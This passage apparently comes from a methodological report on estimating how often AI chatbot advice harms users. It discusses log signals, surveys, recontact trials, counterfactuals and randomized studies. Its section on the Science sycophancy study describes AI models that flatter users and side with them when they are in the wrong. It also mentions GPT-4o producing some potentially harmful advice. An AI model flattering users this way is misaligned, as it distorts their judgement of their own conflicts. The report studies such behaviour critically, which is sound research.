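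False alarms are also more common per user than per message. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 and a typical user sends 50 messages a week, it will wrongly flag about 0.05% of users each week, assuming the mistakes are independent, which is close to OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But its announcement doesn't include the sensitivity or specificity behind its figures, so outsiders can't correct them for classification errors.

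The first two rows describe users' state, whereas Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% mainly describes what Claude did. For example, a suicidal user who gets a good answer and calls a friend still counts towards OpenAI's 0.15%. Those two rows therefore help to estimate the exposure, N, in the chain from questions to reports. The third row is closer to a possible effect of using ChatGPT, although a lonely person might become attached to ChatGPT without being worse off.

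The nearest equivalent in the Claude study is severe vulnerability, which appeared in about one in 300 conversations. That is roughly twice OpenAI's 0.15%, but it doesn't show that Claude's users are more vulnerable, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations instead of users and also included active eating disorders, ongoing abuse and extreme isolation.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of substandard answers in real traffic by 65% to 80%, depending on the category, but it didn't publish the rate itself. A 65% fall could mean going from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the number of people who got a bad answer would be ten times as high in the first case. In test conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% to 97% of the time, but OpenAI chose those conversations to be difficult and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary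 use.

### Rephrasing, complaints and abandonment

Logs also contain indirect signs that a user is unhappy. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant made by Tencent. Users clicked the dislike button 65 times. They repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, so these two signals together were more than 230 times as common as dislikes. The logs also contained 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and 756 cases of skimming.

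Simple rules picked out most of these signals, and a language model then checked the matches. A repeat or rephrasing was a message that closely resembled the user's previous one. Complaints and dismissals were messages that matched a list of phrases. Skimming meant replying too quickly to have read the answer, for example within 15 seconds of a 100-character answer.

None of these signals is clear proof of a bad answer. Someone may ask for another poem because they liked the first. Abandonment is even harder to interpret, because satisfied users leave too. It is more informative after a complaint. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor attempt to fix the problem.

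Conversations with several turns contain a lot of this indirect feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But when they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to detect the feedback, it found only 36%.

Newer and larger models are better at telling good interactions from bad ones, but they still miss many of the bad ones. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,000 good interactions and 1,000 bad ones, as judged by user feedback. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75%, recognising 89% of the good interactions but only 62% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3, an older model, recognised nearly all of the good ones but only 12% of the bad ones. All 26 models judged interactions to be good too often. A model that Hong and colleagues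 trained on users' likes and dislikes recognised more of the bad interactions than Claude Opus 4.7 (72%) but fewer of the good ones (82%).

A test with equal numbers of good and bad interactions makes a grader look more useful than it would be on ordinary traffic. If only 2% of interactions were bad, a grader with Opus 4.7's error rates would flag about 12% of all interactions, and nine in ten of those flags would be wrong.

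Some failures are hard to see because they develop over several messages. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of computer-generated test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic quality check caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. One test customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asks to confirm the order, so a grader has to remember what is in the cart to see the danger.

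The language model inside the quality check had often detected problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about problems with confirming orders or with the cart, but 113 of them ended up under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The final pass-or-fail decision did not use the form anyway. A flagged rate of zero may therefore result more from the software around a grader than from the chatbot's performance, and no formula can turn it into a true rate.

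### Does dissatisfaction track harm?

Conversation logs probably allow only loose inferences about harm. Among the bad interactions in Hong and colleagues' data, the most common failure was an overly long answer, which rarely hurts anyone. They also removed sexual, violent and otherwise harmful conversations, so the data excluded some of the most serious cases. The users had all agreed to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

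Like thumbs-down ratings, rephrased questions tend to identify answers that users already found unsatisfactory and are less likely to act on. A tenant who gets a confusing answer about her eviction deadline may rephrase the question and get the right date. Another tenant gets a clear answer with the wrong date, says thank you and ends the conversation. A provider that used rephrasing to measure harm would count only the first tenant.

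Other evidence supports this. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often users saw rule-breaking posts and how often they made reports that the company confirmed. In the Claude study, users whose beliefs had become distorted mostly kept those beliefs and rarely pushed back.

A provider could have pharmacists check the answers in a random sample of conversations about medicines, for example, and then test whether users rephrased or complained more often after the dangerous ones. If they did, these signals would at least help to find dangerous answers about medicines. Without such a check, a fall in rephrasing might only mean that the chatbot's answers now sound clearer.

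Complaints are more informative when they describe an outcome, as in "I sent the letter and my landlord says it's too late," than when they only criticize the answer, as in "You misunderstood me." Complaints that describe outcomes are rare because the user has to come back after acting on the answer.

### Following the same user over time

Many users come back, but often in a new conversation. A man who asks in March whether his chest pain can wait may ask in April how soon he can exercise after a heart attack. Each conversation looks harmless or ambiguous alone, but together they suggest that he may have waited too long. Linking such conversations could help estimate how many users act on an answer and what happens next. Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations because of their privacy rules, and they list this kind of analysis among the next steps for research.

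The linked history would still have gaps. A user who died or switched to another chatbot wouldn't return, and one who was badly hurt might stay away because of the harm. People who discuss their lives with a chatbot every day would be over-represented. The man might also have had his heart attack an hour after asking, in which case waiting until Monday made no difference. Providers also don't keep everything. Ordinary Claude conversations are kept for a limited time, which is why Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study changes over a year. No such log would cover a pension mistake that surfaces after 35 years.

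Linking conversations also makes a privacy breach much worse. One conversation may mention a rash, while a year of them may include someone's job, town, illnesses and marriage. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that even unlinked logs are hard to anonymise, because an unusual combination of details can identify a person after the names are gone. It recommends controlling access and keeping as little data as possible, instead of relying on deleting names. *CanaryBench* adds that leaks could discourage people from seeking help. If users stopped asking about suicide or abuse because they feared being tracked, the measurement itself would do harm, and the logs would show fewer cases.

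The trade-off between privacy and detail is harder when a harm is rare. A summary of 50 people who regretted sending a message can be vague enough to protect them all. But if only three people had a particular drug reaction after following a chatbot's advice, a description detailed enough to help a doctor might identify them.

A provider could reduce the risk by linking conversations only for a narrow question, such as what happened to people who asked about chest pain, and deleting the links afterwards. Researchers can also ask users for their histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from people who chose to share them with a data company for payment, and the researchers received the histories without direct identifiers. People who sell their chat histories probably differ from those who wouldn't, for example in having fewer embarrassing conversations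 to hide. But they have agreed to take part, and researchers who arranged it in advance could also ask them what they did after the conversation.

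## What do follow-up surveys reveal about what users did?

A log rarely shows what a user did after reading an answer, so researchers have to ask. In a population survey, they ask a sample of the public about past use of AI, usually without seeing any of the conversations. In a recontact study, they go back to users some time after a recorded conversation and question them again. Population surveys can cover every chatbot and estimate how many people in a country have taken a particular action. Recontact studies cover fewer situations, but researchers don't have to rely on users to remember what the chatbot wrote, because they have the record.

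Both designs are mainly useful for estimating p(act), the share of users who act on an answer. Using them to measure harm is much harder.

### Patients who stayed at home

West Health, a US non-profit, and the polling company Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults between October and December 2025. Gallup recruits its panel at random by phone and post, which makes it more representative than a panel of volunteers. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) focuses on respondents who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days. Of these, 14% had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of the AI's information or advice, 11% said AI had given them advice they thought unsafe, and 22% said it had helped them identify a health issue earlier.

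Skipping a visit saves time and money if the problem is a cold, but it can be fatal if the problem is a blood clot. The survey didn't establish which visits people needed, so the 14% is an estimate of how many skipped a visit, not how many were harmed. West Health adds that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. But the question allowed only yes or no, so the 84% are probably the people who said they hadn't skipped a visit, and many of them may have had no reason to see a doctor that month.

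Comparing the 22% with the 14% also doesn't show that AI did more good than harm. The question about skipped visits covered the past 30 days, whereas West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information* shows that the questions about early detection and unsafe advice asked whether these things had ever happened. Respondents also had to guess when they would have caught the problem without AI.

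Many of the 11% who thought some advice was unsafe probably didn't follow it. Another 20% weren't sure whether AI had ever given them unsafe advice.

### Nine million or fourteen million?

West Health projects that about 14 million Americans skipped a visit. It also estimates that 66 million, a quarter of all adults, have used AI for health information. These figures don't match, because 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. For 14% of recent users to equal 14 million people, there would have to be about 100 million recent users.

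The larger figure may still be right. In West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 24% of respondents had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. The press release reports the same group as 59% of recent users. Both can be true only if recent users are about 40% of adults, and the figures for the other health topics imply a similar share. The page for the skipped-visit question, West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, gives a sample size of 2,407, which is 43% of the full sample. Forty per cent of US adults is about 106 million people, and 14% of those is about 15 million.

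But 40% of adults can't have used AI for health information in the past month if only 25% have ever done so. The most likely explanation is that some people said no to a general question and then recognised their own behaviour in a list of specific topics. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 55% of users had got health information from AI built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. Some of them may not think of that as using an AI tool.

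The wording of a question about exposure can therefore change the projected number of skipped visits by more than half. Sampling error matters much less, since it probably moves the 14% by only about two points either way.

### Why KFF's figure is three times as high

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, asked a simpler question in February and March 2026, which was whether people had followed up with a professional after using AI for health advice. Among 407 adults who had used it for physical health advice in the past year, 58% said they had later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About 42% hadn't, three times West Health's 14%. Among 234 who had used it for mental health, 42% said they had followed up with a mental health professional.

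The two results don't conflict, because they count different people. KFF counted everyone who hadn't seen a doctor afterwards, including people whose questions didn't call for one. West Health counted only those who said they would otherwise have gone. That measure is more relevant, but it relies on people judging correctly what they would have done. Some people couldn't have gone anyway. In KFF's poll, 19% of AI health users said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for using AI, and 18% said the same about having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

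These reasons were more common among young adults, who were also less likely to follow up. Of all adults aged 18 to 29, 21% had used AI for physical health advice and not seen a doctor afterwards, about twice the share among older adults. It would be hard to tell whether they didn't see a doctor because a chatbot wrongly reassured them or because they couldn't afford care.

KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek medical care for a physical problem. A survey about missed care could start with this narrower group, asking what their symptoms were, what the AI recommended and what they did. Doctors could then judge which of them should have sought care.

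### Two to three weeks after talking to GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, ran a recontact study in July 2025. 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and answered more questions two to three weeks later (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). About 95% returned for the second session, perhaps partly because it paid better.

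Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about that topic, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or felt undervalued at work. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of the chatbot. In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem. These versions differed in whether the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific, practical advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. Participants assigned to the ninth version were the control group and talked about a hobby or interest.

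At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the controls, who had only discussed hobbies.

Some of the controls had probably followed real suggestions, because GPT-4o gave advice about hobbies too. A gardener who tried a new compost could truthfully say yes. Others may have counted something they were going to do anyway, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered or tried to give a good impression. The analysis also treated following advice as a yes or no, so someone who took up one easy suggestion could count the same as someone who left a job.

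The 16-point difference between the groups doesn't measure the effect of the advice on behaviour either, because the groups got advice about different things. Asking everyone about the same specific action, such as booking a doctor's appointment, and comparing the answers would be more informative.

The effect of personal details is easier to interpret because everyone in that comparison had discussed a problem. When the chatbot had access to these details, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Any tendency to say yes too readily should have affected both groups about equally. The effect is small, but a chatbot that someone has used for a year has far more details about them than one questionnaire provides.

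Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether people were more cautious when more was at stake. They used a model to rate the main advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People said they had followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no clear difference from low-stakes advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The researchers didn't assign problems or stakes at random, so other differences between the participants may have hidden some caution.

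### Nobody saw the harmful messages

The trial doesn't show how often people follow harmful advice, because the researchers screened GPT-4o's messages before participants saw them. A second model, which the researchers had trained on examples rated by professionals such as doctors and career coaches, checked each message. If it flagged one as potentially harmful, GPT-4o wrote another. After the study, the researchers read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages had potentially contained harmful advice. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these messages.

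The 75.6% can't simply be applied to harmful advice, because people may respond to such advice differently. Multiplying it by 0.96% therefore gives only a rough estimate, that about seven people in 1,000 would have followed harmful advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. People may still follow a wrong answer if its explanation is persuasive.

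The 0.96% is uncertain too. The researchers reviewed only flagged messages, so they would have missed any harmful ones the filter didn't flag. The filter was 96% accurate in tests, but those tests left out borderline cases, and the professionals whose ratings it learned from often disagreed. The filter also looked for departures from good practice in everyday advice. Luettgau and colleagues note that the trial didn't test whether GPT-4o's technical advice was accurate, so it can't show how often people would follow a wrong drug dose or legal deadline.

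### Did the advice make people feel better?

Participants completed questionnaires about their mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers into one well-being score. Relative to their starting scores, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than the controls straight after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People whose chatbot had their personal details were by then scoring slightly better than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the controls.

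People who said they had followed the advice reported a larger improvement in well-being than those who said they hadn't. The control group, whose advice was about hobbies, showed the same pattern. Without that comparison, researchers might have credited the advice for the difference. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or some people may give more positive answers in general.

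Without the control group, readers might also have blamed the chatbot for declines in mental health. Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety. The rates were very similar among the controls, so these people would probably have got worse anyway.

These results are mildly reassuring about a single conversation with a filtered chatbot, but average well-being is a poor way to detect rare harm. If the advice had lowered the scores of 1% of people by one point each, the average would have fallen by 0.01. The trial couldn't have detected a drop that small, because the 95% interval for the difference at the follow-up ran from −0.07 to 0.04. Some serious harms might even raise the score for a while; for example, a man with an undiagnosed heart problem may well feel better for three weeks after a chatbot tells him not to worry.

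A provider could run a similar study by messaging people two weeks after they asked about chest pain, but it probably wouldn't get 95% of them to reply. Suppose 50 of 1,000 such users had a bad outcome, and 10% of those 50 reply, compared with 20% of the other 950. The provider would hear from 195 people, five of whom had a bad outcome, and would estimate a rate of 2.6% when the true rate was 5%.

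### Five million Britons

In August 2026, Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) ran the headline "5m+ Brits harmed by AI chatbot advice". The claim came from Uswitch, a British price-comparison service. Uswitch benefits from publicity and may lose users to chatbots that answer questions about energy or broadband deals. But it published its questions and sample sizes, so others can check how it reached the figure.

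The pollster Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults online in July 2026, of whom 837 had turned to AI for advice. Opinium asked those 837 whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% weren't sure. Uswitch calculated that the 23% were equivalent to 9.8% of all UK adults, which is about 5.4 million people out of 55 million.

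The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate of five million is based on about 190 people who said yes. With a sample this size, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 4.7 to 6.1 million. An online survey may also attract people who use AI more than average, and weighting the sample by characteristics such as age wouldn't necessarily correct for that.

The wording is a bigger problem, because "a real problem" could mean anything from a ruined marriage to an hour spent trying to fix a printer with the wrong instructions. When Opinium asked what the problem was, the most common answer was embarrassment or upset (30%), followed by a financial loss (25%), a health scare (24%) and a damaged relationship (21%). A health scare can be very unpleasant without injuring anyone. The question also didn't specify a time period, so the result can't be used to calculate a yearly rate or to tell whether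 newer chatbots are safer.

Uswitch's figures imply that about 1.3 million people, or 2.4% of UK adults, have lost money because of a chatbot's advice. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). That is about eight times Uswitch's rate, even though Pearl.com's question excluded small losses. Americans may rely on chatbots more for investing, which could explain part of the gap, but differences in the questions and in who answered them probably explain much of it.

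### When mistaken answers outnumber real cases

Some people answer yes to a survey question when the true answer is no. They may click carelessly, misread the question, or blame the chatbot for something that would have happened anyway. These false positives matter most when real cases are rare.

In a hypothetical survey of 10,000 chatbot users, 1% have been harmed by an answer. If all 100 of them say yes when asked about harm, and 2% of the other 9,900 say yes by mistake, then 198 of the 298 yes answers are false, or about two-thirds. The table shows how the false share changes with the true rate of harm.

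| True rate of harm | Correct yes answers | Mistaken yes answers | Share of yes answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 160 | 7% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 200 | 95% |

A larger sample wouldn't help, because the false answers would increase in proportion. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct estimates from surveys as well as from classifiers, but it needs the rate of mistaken answers, which is very hard to measure for a question about private life. If 1% of users had suffered harm, and researchers assumed a rate of 1% when it was really 2%, they would estimate that about 2% of users had suffered harm.

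Correcting for a 2% error rate would lower Uswitch's 23% only to about 21%. The vague wording is a better reason to doubt the 23%. But if Uswitch had asked its 837 users about a severe injury that happens to one user in 1,000, it could have expected about one real case and 17 mistaken reports.

Pollsters can remove some careless respondents. KFF's March poll excluded anyone who failed two or more quality checks, such as an attention question or a minimum completion time, and only one person did. These checks can't identify somebody who reads every question carefully but wrongly blames the chatbot for a stomach ache.

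Respondents may also have wrongly blamed the chatbot in a Canadian Medical Association survey, described in CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026). People who had followed AI health advice were five times as likely as those who hadn't to say that it had harmed their health. Some difference is inevitable, because people who didn't follow the advice had little opportunity to be hurt by it. People who are already ill may also be more likely both to follow the advice and to feel worse afterwards.

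### Harms that respondents don't know about

Like complaints, survey questions about harm miss people who haven't noticed it. Someone who didn't realize that a chatbot had given her the wrong advice about a pension would sincerely tell Opinium that no chatbot had ever caused her a problem.

Users' confidence probably makes this worse. In a later poll of 2,480 US adults, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident they could tell whether it was true, compared with 51% of those who used AI for this less often or never. Frequent users may have become better at spotting mistakes, but they may also trust answers they have never checked. In KFF's March poll, 92% of people who had used AI for physical health advice were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers.

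Missed cases lower a survey's estimate of harm and mistaken yes answers raise it, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out. If only 30 of the 100 people harmed in the earlier example know about it, the survey gets 30 correct yes answers and 198 mistaken ones. Its estimate is then 2.3%, more than twice the true rate of 1%, even though it missed 70 real cases. Removing every mistaken yes would lower the estimate to 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate.

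### Asking about actions and outcomes separately

Uswitch asked people to decide in one question whether the advice was wrong, whether they had a real problem and whether the advice had caused it. It would be better to ask what people asked the chatbot, what it recommended, what they did and what happened afterwards. The questions about outcomes could come before any mention of AI. A tenant might report missing a court deadline without blaming the chatbot, and a lawyer could then compare the deadline with the date the chatbot gave her.

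Researchers can even find some unnoticed harms with follow-up surveys. They could ask people about their income, rent and household, whether they had asked a chatbot about housing benefit, and whether they had applied. An adviser could then work out who had missed money they were entitled to. The researchers would still need a comparison group to learn how many would have failed to apply without the chatbot.

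Short recall periods reduce memory errors. People forget minor events and tend to remember striking ones as more recent than they were, which can inflate a count for the past month. West Health's 30-day window is therefore better than Uswitch's "ever" for measuring how often people skip a visit. But if a harm affects one user in 1,000 each month, a survey of 2,400 recent users would include only two or three cases. A 30-day window also misses most harms that take longer to appear. Researchers can find these later harms by asking about a decision soon after it happens, then asking the same people about the result months later.

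In a diary study, participants record each question and what they did about it, ideally on the same day. They can also save the chatbot's answer, so that an expert can check it without relying on the participant's memory. Diaries take effort, so busy or very ill people may stop filling them in. Keeping a diary may also make people more careful. To test for this, researchers could give diaries to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves at the end.

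### List experiments for embarrassing losses

Some people know they followed bad advice but don't want to admit it. Embarrassment seems fairly common among people who use AI. In West Health's survey, 18% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 17% of the adults in Uswitch's survey had told a chatbot something they had never told anyone else.

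A list experiment estimates how many people have had an embarrassing experience without asking any of them to admit to it. Researchers randomly divide the sample into two groups and show one group four harmless statements, such as "I have missed a train this year" and "I have changed my energy supplier". The other group sees the same four plus "I have lost money by following a chatbot's advice". People say only how many of the statements are true for them, so nobody can tell which ones. If the average is 1.80 in the group with four statements and 1.86 in the group with five, the difference of 0.06 means that an estimated 6% lost money this way.

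The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change their answers about the other four. If all four harmless statements are true for someone, answering "five" reveals the loss, so the list should include at least one harmless statement that is true for very few people.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of one statement), the 95% interval around the 6% would run from about −3% to 15%. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give an interval of about 5% to 7%, although it would be too low if many of them hid their losses. A list experiment would need about 77,000 people in each group to get within one percentage point. It could reveal an embarrassing loss that many people have had, but it would need an enormous sample to measure one that affects 1% of users.

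## How can harm be separated from what would have happened anyway?

A woman may correctly tell a pollster that she bought shares on a chatbot's advice and lost money. But if her brother was recommending the same shares, she might have bought them anyway. The advice harmed her only if she would have been better off without it, and she can't observe what would have happened in that case.

Statisticians define the effect of the AI on one person as the difference between two outcomes:

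Effect = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

Here Y is 1 if something bad happens to that person and 0 if it doesn't. Only one of Y(with AI) and Y(without AI) occurs, and the other is the counterfactual. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his chest pain, waits until Monday to get help and ends up with heart damage. Then Y(with AI) is 1. If he would have waited until Monday anyway, with the same result, Y(without AI) is also 1 and the effect is zero, however bad the answer was.

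Researchers can't measure the difference an AI makes to one person, but they can estimate the average difference by randomly assigning who uses it. In a large trial, the two groups will be similar in other ways, so the outcomes of the group without the AI show roughly what would have happened to the AI group otherwise. Nobody in the trial has to notice a harm or connect it with an answer, as long as the researchers record what happens to both groups.

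An average can still hide harm. The table sorts 1,000 imaginary users by what would happen to them.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Fine with or without the AI | 947 |
| Bad with or without the AI | 45 |
| Bad only with the AI | 3 |
| Bad only without the AI | 5 |

If an AI harmed three people in every 1,000 and saved five, a large trial would show 48 bad outcomes per 1,000 with the AI and 50 without it. Researchers would correctly conclude that the AI prevents two on balance, but they couldn't tell that it also harmed three. The totals would be the same if the AI harmed nobody and saved two, or if it harmed 48 and saved 50. Researchers can learn a little more by analysing groups separately, such as people with chest pain and people with colds, since the AI may hurt one group while it helps the other.

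### Compared with what?

The outcome without AI depends on what would replace it. A trial that compares AI with no help shows whether AI advice is better than nothing. A trial that compares AI with a search engine, a friend or a professional shows whether people should switch from that source to AI. A provider deciding which version of its AI to release needs a comparison between two versions.

Suppose 1,000 people have a worrying symptom. If they get no help, 50 have a bad outcome. The number is 40 if they use a search engine, 20 if they call a nurse, 45 if they use an old chatbot and 35 if they use a new one. The new chatbot prevents 15 bad outcomes compared with no help, 5 compared with search and 10 compared with the old chatbot, but it leads to 15 more bad outcomes than calling a nurse would.

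The chatbot's effect on the public depends on what its users would have done without it. With the chatbot, 35 users have a bad outcome. If 60% would otherwise have searched, 30% done nothing and 10% rung the nurse, 41 would have had a bad outcome, so the chatbot prevents six. If half would have searched and half rung the nurse, only 30 would have had a bad outcome, so the chatbot causes five more.

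The researcher Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that people interpreting studies of chatbots often forget that a chatbot's effect depends on what it is compared with. In one experiment he cites, people spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and it didn't fall in the other two. GPT-3 reduced loneliness compared with YouTube but made little difference compared with a stranger. The experiment had no group that spent the time with friends, which might have reduced loneliness more than GPT-3 did.

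The choice of comparison can matter in law too. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm by leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different version of the AI, or with another source of advice.

To judge the effect on society, Tappin would compare chatbots with whatever people would otherwise have done. Researchers first have to find out what that alternative is. It isn't always a doctor, since some people turn to AI because they can't afford one.

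### The sycophancy study in *Science*

Tappin's main example is a study of sycophancy that received a lot of attention. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 AI models took the user's side. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

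The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The team randomly assigned them either a sycophantic version, which endorsed what they had done, or one that disapproved. The sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

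Tappin accepts that the study measures the difference between the two versions well, but objects that this difference isn't the harm of using a sycophantic chatbot instead of doing something else. In one experiment, the comparison AI had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people's friends would respond like that. The human answers behind the 49% figure came from strangers on the internet and advice columnists, who may be less sympathetic than a spouse.

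The published figures imply that participants in the live chat rated themselves at about 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic AI and 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2 after talking to nobody, the sycophantic AI accounts for the whole gap. If they would have rated themselves at 5.0 instead, most of the gap comes from the disapproving AI making them doubt themselves. If talking to a loyal friend would have left them at 5.5, the sycophantic AI made them less self-righteous than the friend would have. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

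Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare with. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral version, partly by using a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This result makes it more likely that the disapproving version produced part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, although they measured different outcomes.

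The *Science* study still shows that a provider's choice of version can change how users see a conflict. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did, so a provider that made its chatbot much more critical could expect users to be more willing to apologise. It could also expect them to like the chatbot less, because participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. Whether more apologies would be good depends on who was at fault, which nobody established for the participants' own conflicts.

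Summaries of the study can easily omit these limits. The experiments measured people's judgements and intentions and didn't follow what happened to their relationships, but the OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Advice Due to Excessive Flattery, Study Finds*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the study as an incident with realised harm.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

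Comparing AI with people's usual sources of help can give a very different result from testing the AI alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

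The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the NHS's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table's 47% for the control group comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and is consistent with the odds ratio that Bean and colleagues published.

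| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | no clear difference from AI users |

People who used AI were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing the right care. Participants across all four groups chose the right care 43% of the time, while GPT-4o on its own did so 64.7% of the time. An auditor comparing those figures might have predicted that GPT-4o would improve people's choices by about 20 percentage points, but people who used it did no better than the control group.

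The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, much less often than they identified one when tested alone, and participants often left it out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues found that in 16 of the 30 conversations they read, the participant's first message left out important information. In two other conversations, participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

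Every group in the study had some help, so it can't show whether AI or search was better than nothing. It ran between August and October 2024, and current models are much better. They may also be better at asking for missing details, which would help with one of the main problems. Search engines, the control condition, now often put an AI summary above their results, so a repeat of the trial would partly compare AI with AI.

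Reiter adds that people pretending to be ill may behave differently from real patients, who care more about the answer and already have their own ideas about what is wrong.

### Offering a chatbot to real patients

Researchers usually can't make real patients use a chatbot, but they can offer it to a random half of them. In this encouragement design, they compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, including those who ignored it. This gives the effect of the offer. The effect of using the chatbot is then:

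Effect of use = effect of the offer / increase in the share who use it

The formula assumes that the offer affects patients only by getting them to use the chatbot. If the offer also prompts people to write down questions for their doctor, the formula wrongly counts the effect of doing so as an effect of the chatbot. It also assumes that the offer doesn't put anyone off using a chatbot, and that one patient's offer doesn't change another's treatment. The estimate applies only to people who use the chatbot because of the offer.

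Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this kind of design at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the hospital sent a random half of them a link to a chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it. The analysis covers 11,666 visits. Patients who received a link used the chatbot before 17% of their visits.

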